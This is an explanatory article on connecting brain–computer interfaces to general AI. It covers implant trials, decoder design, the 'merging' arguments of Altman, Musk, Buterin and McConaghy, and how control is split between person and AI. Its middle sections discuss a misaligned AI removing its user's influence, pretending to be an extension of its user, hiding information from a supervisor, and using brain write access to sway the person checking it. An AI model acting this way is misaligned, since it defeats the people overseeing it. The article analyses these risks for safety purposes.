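# Connecting a human brain to a general AI: how to judge control, consent, trust and governance

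## What a link between a brain and a general AI consists of

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or data. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. People with paralysis have tried BCIs in clinical trials since 2004, and have used them to write, operate a computer and move robotic arms. A general AI is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual task, unlike a program built for one job such as reading X-rays. A link joins a BCI and a general AI into a single system, and the person whose brain it connects is called the linked person.

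No publicly known link lets a general AI write freely to a human brain. Some parts of such a link have worked in people for years, while others are still only funded plans.

### One signal, from neuron to action

A 68-year-old woman in Michigan has primary lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and her speech has become very hard to understand. She is the first participant in a trial of Connexus, an implant from the Texas company Paradromics. When she tries to say "p", neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire in the pattern for that sound, although her mouth can no longer produce it clearly. More than 400 electrodes pick up the firing. A thin wire under the skin carries the signal down her neck to a transceiver in her chest, which sends it wirelessly to a receiver connected to a computer. The computer runs a decoder,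 software that estimates from brain signals what a person intends or says. The decoder identifies the sound, combines it with neighbouring sounds into words, and builds a sentence that a synthetic voice reads out. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes this path. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the woman had talked with her grandchildren by telephone in this way, but this is so far a company claim about one person.

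AI enters at the step from sounds to sentence. Brain signals are noisy, and the patterns for "p" and "b" can look alike. A common design therefore gives every candidate sentence two marks, one for how well it fits the recorded signals and one for how likely it is as English, and picks the sentence with the highest total:

score = log P(signals | sentence) + λ · log P(sentence)

The second mark comes from a language model, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. If the recording fits "pat" and "bat" about equally well, and the word before was "baseball", the language model gives "bat" a higher mark, which decides the result. The result is usually what the person meant, but part of it came from statistics about other people's sentences.

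The best-documented user of such a system is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells for movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a peer-reviewed paper, calls him T15. He joined the trial in 2023, aged 45, and surgeons implanted four arrays of 64 electrodes each in his brain. Until then he had communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. His software also feeds recently decoded sentences to the language model as context. He grades each decoded sentence, and the grades include "one word wrong" at his request.

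In a link, the decoded sentence would go to a general AI, which would answer it or act on it. A crude version is already possible, since anyone who can move a cursor with a BCI can open a chatbot and type. The AI then receives ordinary text and has no access to the brain signals behind it.

Write access is the part of the link that carries signals from the machine to the brain. An electrode that passes a small current can make nearby neurons fire or disturb their rhythm. Doctors have used such stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease for decades. Some epilepsy implants work as a closed loop, which means they record brain activity, detect the start of a seizure and stimulate without a command from the patient. These devices run narrow programs for one illness and don't use general AI.

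### Four ways to reach the brain

The choice of sensor fixes how much the decoder has to work with and what the person's body pays for it.

| Sensor | What it can read | What it can write | Cost to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the brain | Firing of single neurons and small groups, close to the electrode | Electrical stimulation at the same spot, in some devices | Brain surgery, scarring, wear over the years |
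| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Combined activity of many neurons near the vessel | Nothing in Synchron's present use | A catheter procedure and a permanent object in a vein |
| Electrodes on the scalp | Blurred activity of very large groups | Nothing by themselves; separate stimulators act coarsely through the skull | No surgery |
| Ultrasound | Blood flow today; neural activity itself if added proteins work | Some change in neural activity, still under research | Depends on the design; may need an implant and gene therapy |

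Electrodes in the brain have by far the longest record. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) summarises a November 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that reviewed 2,289 recording sessions with 20 implants in 14 people. All 14 took part in BrainGate, a network of academic trials, and had Utah arrays, which are silicon chips with 96 electrodes. Some implants still recorded neurons after 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes picked up single neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. The implants varied widely, however, and three of the 20 lost much of their signal within the first year. Of the 14 arrays tested for decoding movement, 11 gave useful information throughout. The researchers belong to BrainGate, had no comparison group and used cursor tasks on a screen for their tests, so the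 study is good evidence that the hardware can last but weaker evidence about daily life.

In the BrainGate data, decoding improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 electrodes to 200 helps about as much as going from 200 to 400. This matters for every plan for a richer link, because each channel added in the same patch of cortex improves decoding less than the one before. Channels in other parts of the brain might carry different information, but the BrainGate data are not enough to establish that.

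*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* counted 68 device-related adverse events in 14 BrainGate participants over 12,203 days of implantation, or about two per person per year. Most were skin irritation around the connector that sticks out of the head, according to Infobae. Six were serious, though none forced surgeons to remove an implant. Newer wireless implants have no such connector, so they may largely avoid the skin problems. But they can still damage the brain, and the deeper the electrodes go, the greater the risk of injuring tissue and of scarring that weakens the signal.

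Synchron avoids opening the skull by using the Stentrode, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) describes how doctors push it through the jugular vein in the neck until it rests over the motor cortex. However, the vessel wall keeps the electrodes at a distance from the neurons, and the vein must stay open around the device for as long as it is there.

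Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), does almost no physical harm but gives the poorest signal, because skull and skin blur together the activity of millions of neurons. AI can make up for some of this. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes a 2025 system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that pairs EEG with a camera-based AI. The AI infers from the scene what the user is trying to reach and helps move a cursor or robotic arm toward it. This suggests that with a less invasive sensor, more of the result has to come from the AI.

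Ultrasound might avoid that trade-off, if it works. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that it can image most of the brain at a resolution of a hundred microns, about the width of a hair. Ordinary ultrasound mostly shows changes in blood flow, however, which lag behind the neurons' activity. Merge Labs therefore wants to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity directly visible to ultrasound. Norman's colleague Mikhail Shapiro points to the safe use of ultrasound on unborn babies. That supports the safety of brief imaging, but it is little evidence about a device used all day and none about the proteins, which would presumably need gene therapy to reach the neurons.

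Nobody can yet rank the implanted designs by safety. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence on implants in the brain, on its surface and in its veins. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, researchers count exposure in different ways, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu treats stimulation as an exposure on top of the implant itself and warns against calling any design generally safe.

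### Four arrangements between person and AI

Whatever the sensor, control depends on how much the AI adds between the brain signal and the result.

The simplest arrangement is decoding, in which the AI only works out which command the person is giving. For example, a cursor moves left because the person tried to move it left. Participants in the BrainGate, Neuralink and Synchron trials use decoding today.

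In completion, the person begins or aims and the AI fills in the rest. This is a form of shared control, in which the person's signals and the machine's own judgement together determine the action. People have already used such systems. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with paralysis steered a robotic arm towards an object while a vision system helped with the grasp. Speech decoders with a language model are also a form of completion, although their developers usually call it decoding. In practice, a system counts as completion if its output can settle something the brain signals left open, such as whether a word is "pat" or "bat".

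In delegation, an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal) acts on what it infers the person wants, without a command for each step. No known published study has shown this in people with a BCI. Delegation differs from using a BCI to type an instruction to an ordinary AI agent, which is already possible. Someone who types "book me a train to Leeds" can read the sentence before sending it, but an intention that software infers from neural activity comes with no text to check unless the designers add it.

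In the last arrangement, writing, the AI also decides when and how to stimulate the brain. The epilepsy implants mentioned above are a narrow medical version of this. Giving a general AI that role is still speculative. Writing could be combined with any of the other three arrangements, so a link might decode commands faithfully and still change the state of the brain that issues them.

### Two meanings of autonomy

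Engineers and ethicists mean different things by "autonomy". Engineers mean system autonomy, the degree to which a machine acts without human direction, as in the "autonomous robotics" in the title of the robotic-arm study. Ethicists mean personal autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their life by their own values and reasons. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first trial participant, meant something close to this when he spoke of regaining autonomy that he had lost through his disability.

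System autonomy and personal autonomy can rise together. A robotic arm that closes its own fingers around a cup has more system autonomy than one that needs a signal for every joint, and its user gains personal autonomy because she can drink when she likes without calling a carer. But greater system autonomy can also reduce personal autonomy. If an agent answers her messages based on a guess at her mood, the system has again become more autonomous, but she may have lost some say over her friendships. A claim that a BCI "increases autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the autonomy is the system's or the user's.

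### Neuralink, Synchron and Merge Labs at the end of 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to place thin, flexible threads in the brain. Arbaugh received the first implant in January 2024. Within weeks, some of the threads had slipped out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes, according to a company statement quoted in Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*. Neuralink says that changes to the recording algorithm more than made up for the loss. The company has since implanted more than 30 people. Its first patient in Britain had surgery in October 2025 and was moving a cursor the next day, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

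In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the larger kind of study the agency requires before a company may sell a device. The trial, called LINK, is for people with ALS. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental. The company did not say how many people would take part or for how long.

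*Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays Neuralink's claims about its decoder. Participants have used their implants for more than 50,000 hours, and Neuralink used the recordings to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that engineers adapt to particular tasks. The training was self-supervised: the model learned regularities in the signals without anyone labelling what each person was trying to do. Decoders built on it reportedly stay usable for weeks instead of days, and some participants now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software infers the user wants, which moves its product from decoding towards completion.

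The speed record is 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink says is faster than most able-bodied people. Neuralink (2024) had reported 4.6 and later 8.0 in its first participant's early sessions. The measure combines speed and accuracy in a task where the user picks highlighted cells in a grid. On a grid of 900 cells, a correct pick carries just under 10 bits, so the new record would mean a little more than one correct pick per second. This is comparable to fast mouse use and far from a transfer of thoughts.

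No known peer-reviewed paper supports any of these decoder claims, but they are plausible because academic work points the same way. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Miller, Bouchard and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans improved decoding on eight further tasks. Neuralink's figure is 25 times larger, but it counts hours of use, and nobody outside the company can tell how varied or clean the recordings from those hours are.

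Synchron has had a worse year. Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received its first device and used it to send messages, shop online and operate Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Vision Pro headset. The second version, which is fully wireless, entered trials in spring 2026. Synchron has paused them because of a performance problem in the cable between the implant and its electronics, Infobae reports, citing an investigation by *Wired*. The company says that it chose to pause the trials and that it found no safety problem. A coordinator at one of the trial sites also told *Wired* that safety was not the reason. Synchron is cutting jobs and developing another device that would go beyond blood vessels. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* describes the company's plan with the chip maker Nvidia for a "brain foundation model" trained on neural data. That data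 will be slow to arrive, because Synchron has ten first-generation users and a stalled trial. Both companies had a mechanical part fail in people, a thread at Neuralink and a cable at Synchron, and Neuralink compensated for the failure with software.

Merge Labs has no device in people. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. OpenAI promises in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) to work with the laboratory on foundation models, which makes it a supplier of AI as well as an investor. It also expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This is the clearest statement by a leading AI developer of an ambition to move from decoding towards delegation, but it comes with no results.

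The founders eventually want a device for the general public, partly because they expect very capable AI soon and think people will need a better way to use it. But according to Core Memory, no present gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain to deliver the proteins, and enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years".

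## Whether a faster link would keep people in control of more capable AI

Merge Labs' plans draw on an idea older than the company, which technologists have discussed for about a decade as "merging". The idea is that humans and AI should become one system so that people keep a part in the decisions of superhuman AI. Clinical trials do not test this proposal. An implant has let a man with ALS express himself in writing again, but nobody has asked him to use it to supervise a machine that thinks faster than he does.

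### The case for merging

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a close partnership between mind and computer in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), decades before the first BCI trials. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on preparing to think, such as finding data and plotting graphs. Computers could do that work far faster, so he wanted a person to set the goals and judge the results while a computer did the routine steps, quickly enough for the two to work through a problem together. He hoped for better displays and machines that understand speech, not implants. He also thought the partnership might be temporary, because machines could eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking.

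Later advocates want to avoid the ending that Licklider accepted. Altman (2017) assumes in *The Merge* that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He adds that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will clash. He thinks it would be better to have both on one team, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". A merge in his sense can mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. This is odd evidence for a proposal about control, because Altman admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist, so in his own example getting closer to the machine has reduced the person's control.

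Elon Musk's argument, which Tim Urban of the blog Wait But Why reports in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), is more about engineering. Musk assumes that AI will overtake people and could leave them in the position of a house cat. He also assumes that the connection between people and computers is too slow, especially when people send information, because they can take in a whole screen at once but have to reply on a phone with two thumbs. He describes the brain as having layers, with a limbic system that handles drives and emotions and a cortex that reasons, and says most people are happy to have both. He thinks a digital layer with a fast enough connection could feel just as much a part of the person, and that if many people had one, no single company, government or AI would hold all the power.

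Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argues for merging people with AI in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) because he finds the alternatives worse. He assumes that someone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, unless a world government polices every small group with a few graphics chips. He doubts that people could control such an AI while remaining separate from it. He compares them to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave, and thinks the adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. He also expects societies that give people a smaller role to outperform those that insist on human control. Even if the AI were friendly, he thinks people would live comfortably but as pets. Because a person using tools by hand could not keep up with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, Buterin proposes BCIs that would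 cut the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps uploading minds to computers, would come later.

Whether life as a pet would be so bad is a value judgement, and Rob Wiblin challenged Buterin on it when interviewing him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Wiblin had enjoyed his childhood, when others made the important decisions, and could imagine adjusting to something similar. Buterin pointed to people with more than ten million dollars who carry on working. Wiblin thought such people get more attention than the many who like a quiet life, but he granted that a minority would be enough to pursue the project. Wiblin also suspects that merging is a vain hope.

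In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, a podcast interview from early 2024, the AI and blockchain entrepreneur Trent McConaghy predicts superintelligent AI in three to ten years. He expects any pause to fail because a single defector could overtake everyone who kept to it, and he doubts that anyone could switch off an AI that had spread across many computers. People might then matter as little to it as ants matter to people. Because computer chips have improved exponentially for decades, McConaghy wants to couple each brain to a chip that serves as a second processor. The chip would start out weaker than the brain and grow more powerful, while the brain corrected it continuously. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI shifts towards the answers they prefer, but here each linked person would train their own AI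 in real time.

McConaghy proposes that companies sell headsets for everyday uses such as silent messaging, and let demand for better performance lead buyers towards implants. At least millions of people would have to take part, but only a few dozen have such implants today.

The arguments of Musk, Buterin and McConaghy also depend on the assumption that a fast enough connection would keep the AI serving the person. Most of the objections challenge this assumption.

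### What exactly would merge

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, has the fullest collection of arguments for and against using BCIs to help with alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what people actually want. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, looked for a published explanation of how merging with AI would help and found none. This is worrying because a company exists to pursue the idea.

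niplav therefore works out what the word could mean. One possibility is to replace the part of an AI most likely to go wrong with a human. The AI might handle short-term steps, for example, while people with BCIs made the long-term plans. Another is to let the person override what the AI is about to do. These are at least designs that someone could build and test, but neither obviously needs a brain implant. A person can make a plan at a desk and press a stop button with a finger.

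niplav's main objection is that most merging proposals only describe faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers or inspect its internal workings. A BCI might let the same person do these things sooner and take in more at once. But if no known method of supervising a highly capable AI is reliable, using one twice as fast won't make it reliable. niplav concedes that enough extra speed can sometimes amount to a difference in kind, and this reply has some force. For example, a driver who is warned slightly earlier may be able to brake in time to avoid a collision. But the driver already knows that braking works, whereas no method is known to work for controlling superhuman AI.

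Musk's comparison with the layers of the brain does not show that a faster link would keep people in control. niplav objects that the limbic system is not an optimiser with its own goals that is more intelligent than the cortex. The two also develop in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI could keep running after its user died, so it has no built-in reason to look after them.

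### The person as the slow part

Suppose an AI agent takes 1 second to work out each step and then waits 10 seconds for a person to approve it. Each cycle lasts 11 seconds, of which the person takes 10, or 91%. In general, if the AI's step takes *a* seconds and the approval takes *h*, then

human share of the cycle = h / (h + a)

A link that cuts approval to 1 second lowers the share to 50%. If the AI then becomes ten times faster, the share returns to 91%.

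| | AI step | Approval | Whole cycle | Human share | Speed advantage of an AI that skips approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 1 s | 10 s | 11 s | 91% | 11 times |
| Link | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s | 50% | 2 times |
| Link, AI ten times faster | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.1 s | 91% | 11 times |

The link lets the person and the AI together complete 5.5 times as many steps as before. But the last column is what matters for deciding whether to keep a person in the loop, and there the gain disappears once the AI catches up. That would take about three years and four months if AI speed doubled every year. niplav similarly argues that a link that makes people twice as good at supervising AI loses its advantage once the AI is twice as fast or twice as capable. To keep its advantage, the link would have to improve as fast as the AI does, which its neurons can't do.

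The example also assumes that people would judge ten times faster as well as answer faster, which favors the link. Approval consists mostly of reading, understanding and deciding. Suppose those take 8 of the 10 seconds and typing the answer takes the other 2. A link that eliminated the typing would leave a cycle of 9 seconds, with the person taking up 89% of it.

A much easier way to speed up the work, without surgery, is to have the person approve it less often. If they approve it only after every hundredth step, the original AI works for 100 seconds and waits for 10, so the human share of the time falls to 9%. But 99 steps then go by before anyone checks them. A link would be worth having if it let people check more of those steps properly, which depends on how quickly people can think.

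### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The calculation is simplest for typing. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. A letter of English text carries only about one bit on average, because readers can often guess it from the letters before it, as with the "u" after a "q". The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

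The fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which the hands hardly matter. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and one champion took about 5.5 seconds to do so. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. The champion therefore took in roughly 12 bits per second, close to the figure for typing, before moving a piece. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything that reaches it.

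If the estimate is right, Musk has misidentified the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Neuralink already claims a cursor-control record of about that rate. The comparison is loose, because the cursor test takes almost no thought, but it suggests that able-bodied people have little to gain in this kind of output.

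McConaghy would disagree. He believes he thinks much faster than he can talk, and that people could exchange pictures straight from the visual part of the brain instead of describing them in words. That might well save time, but the cube solver was not talking either and still took in only about 12 bits per second. A supervisor can also use a detailed image only as fast as they can understand it.

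Paradromics, which makes implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, has published two replies. *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* questions the assumption that 10 bits per second captures everything that matters. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, Angle accepts an output of 10 to 50 bits per second for cognition and behaviour but argues that human experience also includes rich sensation and full control of a body. This is a fair point about medical devices. Someone carrying a full cup across a room makes countless small corrections without deciding on any of them, so a count of deliberate choices leaves them out. A decoder may also need a great deal of neural data to recover a few bits reliably. But none of this speeds up judgement, and a person whose implant moves a robotic hand well could still need ten seconds to decide whether a contract is a good idea.

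Nick Bostrom had reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014) by considering data entering the brain. In his second chapter, he points out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the brain has a lot of specialised tissue for interpreting them. Sending more data would do little unless that tissue improved as well. He adds that brain surgery is dangerous and that healthy people can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the head. As niplav notes, Bostrom was asking whether BCIs are a likely route to superintelligence, although people sometimes cite the chapter as proof that BCIs can't make AI safe. His argument undermines the hope that linked people could keep pace with AI, but it doesn't settle whether a slower person with a link could still do something useful for safety.

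### Competition and misaligned AI

A person who slows the system down can stay in it as long as nobody minds the delay. Buterin's own argument against human masters is therefore also a problem for merging. If competition favours societies in which people take a back seat, it should also favour an AI that doesn't have to wait for a linked person over one that does. niplav expects this to happen once AI is better than people at most parts of a task, because the person then holds the AI back instead of improving the result.

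McConaghy admits this is a serious risk and calls it an open question whether linked people could keep up. He hopes their head start will help, because people own nearly all the money, factories and computers today, while a new AI would begin with very little. That advantage shrinks whenever someone hands a decision or a budget to an AI because the AI does the job better.

His host, Jim Rutt, offered chess as a more hopeful precedent. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Rutt said, teams of people and computers went on beating computers alone for about 18 years. McConaghy had seen something similar in chip design. His software produced circuits that experts could tell would never work, and adding the experts' knowledge made the tools much better. Both examples support the idea of partnership, but neither involved a BCI. People helped because they had knowledge the software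 lacked, and they could supply it through an ordinary screen. In chess, the teams lost their advantage when people had nothing left to add to the programs' play.

An AI whose goals differ from its user's, whether it is hostile or indifferent, has a reason to remove the user's influence, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere. niplav concludes that merging works only if the AI is already aligned, in which case merging is no longer needed as a safeguard. The argument applies most clearly to an AI that pursues one goal as far as it can, which niplav assumes for lack of a better mathematical description. Real systems may be less single-minded. Even so, it is hard to see how a faster connection would restrain an AI that resisted control, and write access to the brain would give the AI a way to influence the person who is supposed to be checking it.

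McConaghy's answer is to start with a weak chip. While the chip has only a tenth of the brain's power, the person can easily notice and correct its mistakes. He hopes that by the time it is a thousand times more powerful, years of correction will have made it share the person's aims, or even become part of the person. The early stages sound workable, and engineers could test them. But success with a weak chip is poor evidence about a strong one, because the user can check almost everything the weak chip does but almost nothing the strong one does. McConaghy also grants that an AI might only pretend to be an extension of its user.

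Buterin argues that people who give feedback at every step have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, so the AI has less opportunity to do something nobody wanted. This is probably the best safety argument for close cooperation. It doesn't require people to keep up with the fastest possible AI, but they must accept slower results, which Buterin elsewhere expects to put them at a competitive disadvantage. He also says that the dangers of BCIs, including their use by powerful people to get further ahead, would be worse with AI that operates independently. He would like an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work instead of companies with closed products. That might make a link easier to inspect, but it would not make people think faster.

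Even supporters worry that a faster link will come too late. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, puts a major upgrade of the human mind about 15 years away and the loss of human control about six years away, both with wide margins of error. The post still supports more work on BCIs, in the hope of bringing the upgrade forward and delaying the loss of control. One reader put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that nobody can yet raise average human intelligence significantly and that testing alone would take that long. These are personal guesses, but for merging to work in time, BCIs would have to progress unusually fast and AI unusually slowly.

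A commenter under the same post suggests a more realistic goal. Enhanced people might keep up with rapidly improving AI for a few weeks or months at most, after which the combined system would basically be an AI. Enhancement would therefore have to help early, by improving people's decisions about the first very capable systems. The arithmetic above does not rule this out, because the advantage need only be temporary, but it would also have to favour safety. niplav points out that BCIs would presumably help the researchers who make AI more powerful as much as those who try to make it safe. The two effects could cancel out unless BCIs made people wiser as well as cleverer.

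### Brain data as an aid to training AI

A more modest proposal is to use brain recordings to teach AI what people want, rather than to help people keep pace with it. The link would only need to read from the brain, and the people who provide the data could disconnect afterwards.

Developers already train AI on human judgements, often by asking a person to pick the better of two answers. Each choice gives the AI at most one bit of information, so someone who makes a choice every 10 seconds for half an hour supplies no more than 180 bits. A brain recording from the same half hour might also reveal how confident the person was, or whether the losing answer seemed boring, confusing or offensive. One extra bit per choice would double the information from each session. The AI might then learn why people made their choices as well as what they chose.

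Nobody knows yet whether brain signals would do this better than a longer questionnaire. Researchers would first have to learn which signal means "confused" and which means "offended", probably by asking people, and the signals may vary from person to person. Some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes pick up little.

Deciding what to measure is a harder problem. niplav doubts that the brain keeps a person's ultimate values separate from their habits and short-term aims, where an AI could read them. A recording captures a reaction, and people often react warmly to things they would reject on reflection. An AI rewarded by a brain signal also has an incentive to produce that signal by any means that works. Social media companies already tune their feeds to people's involuntary reactions, which causes the loss of attention that Altman complains about in *The Merge*.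 A brain signal would be a more intimate measure of the same kind, so developers would be wise to use it alongside people's considered answers, not in place of them.

Brain data could also help with supervision. niplav suggests that a linked person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice something suspicious, such as an attempt to hide information in harmless-looking text. But the person would have to understand the reasoning as fast as the AI produces it, so the limit on human thinking applies again. It would be less demanding to have software flag steps that a supervisor approved despite seeming uneasy, so that someone could review them.

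In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours comparing ideas of this kind. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists six groups of them, from using brain signals as a reward to simulating a whole brain on a computer. The participants ranked the groups by how feasible they were, how long they would take and how much they would help if they worked. They expected the most helpful ideas to be the least feasible and the slowest. The exception was "cyborgism", which mixes human and AI thinking and comes closest to merging the two. They expected it to be slow and difficult without a correspondingly large benefit.

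The participants chose which question to work on, and nobody chose cost, so the organisers did that ranking themselves. The exercise therefore records the first impressions of a small, interested group. The organisers also noted that work on the brain depends on new hardware and ethical review, which usually take longer than writing software.

Research on the internal workings of AI models has no such delays, and niplav uses it as the standard any BCI project should have to beat. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still thought studying the models directly was the better investment.

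## Dividing control between the person and the AI

A link between a brain and an AI needs a rule for when the person's brain signals indicate one thing and the AI predicts another. Engineers build this rule into the software, often as a number the user never sees, and it can determine what the person appears to say.

### How a weight settles a disagreement

Suppose a researcher asks a paralysed man whether he wants to continue in a trial of his implant, and he tries to answer "I want to stop". The recording is noisy, but it favours "I want to stop" over "I want to stay" by 3 to 1. The language model in his decoder, which uses only the conversation so far, favours "stay" by 9 to 1.

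The decoder multiplies the two sets of odds, but first it raises the model's odds to the power λ, the same weight as in the scoring formula for speech decoders:

odds of "stay" against "stop" = 1/3 × 9^λ

With the model at full weight (λ = 1), the combined odds are 3 to 1 for "stay", a probability of 75%. At λ = 0.5, the model's odds shrink from 9 to the square root of 9, which is 3, and the brain signals exactly offset them. Below 0.5, the combined odds favor the option the brain signals support.

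| Weight λ | Probability of "stay" | What the voice says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | "I want to stay" |
| 0.75 | 63% | "I want to stay" |
| 0.5 | 50% | A tie |
| 0.25 | 37% | "I want to stop" |
| 0 | 25% | "I want to stop" |

The man's brain activity is the same in every row. Engineers usually pick the weight that gives the fewest errors on test sentences, and in this case their choice determines whether he appears to leave the trial.

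If both sets of odds are accurate, full weight is reasonable, because "stay" is the better guess and will be right three times out of four. But all the errors fall on the times when the person means "stop". Imagine 1,000 such questions, where the person means "stay" 900 times and "stop" 100 times, and the brain signals point to the right answer 75% of the time. At full weight the system answers "stay" every time, so it gets 900 answers right and misses every "stop". If the system follows the brain signals instead, it gets only 750 right, because it turns 225 "stays" into "stops", but it gets 75 of the 100 "stops" right. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would choose full weight and not notice the missed "stops".

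One remedy is for the system to weigh how bad each error would be. If it estimates a 25% chance that the person means "stop", it should still act on "stop" if missing a real one would be more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true when the person may be trying to leave a trial or halt a robotic arm.

The system could also ask again whenever its two sources disagree, which would happen in 300 of the 1,000 cases. If the person could answer clearly, 975 answers would be right. But the second answer has to come through the same noisy implant. If that answer is also right only 75% of the time, the total falls to 900, no better than at full weight, although 56 of the "stops" get through instead of none. Asking again therefore helps most when the person has a second, more reliable way to reply, such as an eye movement.

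Movement adds a complication, because a system can average two movements, which it can't do with two sentences. A simple blend is

movement = (1 − w) × the person's command + w × the AI's command

If a wheelchair user steers left around a post and the AI steers right, giving both commands equal weight drives the chair into the post, even though either path alone would have been safe. Designers can avoid this by letting the machine take over a whole stretch of the task once it detects a particular brain signal. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, such takeovers can outperform direct brain control, but users preferred more control.

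Other designs let the person steer and limit the machine to safety functions. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered, or 27%, explicitly discussed shared control, mostly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. The machine's role ranges from only reporting what its sensors detect to doing much of the navigating.

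*Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinated several robots, at levels from direct neural control to naming a goal. More machine autonomy reduced the users' workload without making the work less accurate or efficient, which is a good reason to give the machine more autonomy. This is compatible with the finding that users wanted more control, because people can find a task easier and still dislike how it was done. But a team that measures only speed and effort will tend to give the AI a bigger share of control than its users would choose.

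### The UCLA copilot

The clearest recent test of how much an AI can add used the camera-assisted EEG system mentioned earlier, which Jonathan Kao's laboratory built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the experiment. Four people wore electrode caps; three had no movement problems and one was paralysed from the waist down. The AI copilot used the camera's view and the movements that a decoder had extracted from the EEG.

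In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second, they used the robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the AI. Cursor performance improved 3.9 times for the paralysed man and 2.1 times for the others, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not complete the task without it.

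That last result is the most impressive and also the hardest to interpret. A camera and a robotic arm can move blocks with no brain involved, so comparing performance with and without the AI doesn't show how much the man contributed. It would help to add a third condition in which the AI received random signals in place of his. If the blocks still reached the right places, the AI had been moving them with almost no contribution from him. If they ended up in random places, his signals had been choosing the goal and the AI had only been carrying it out.

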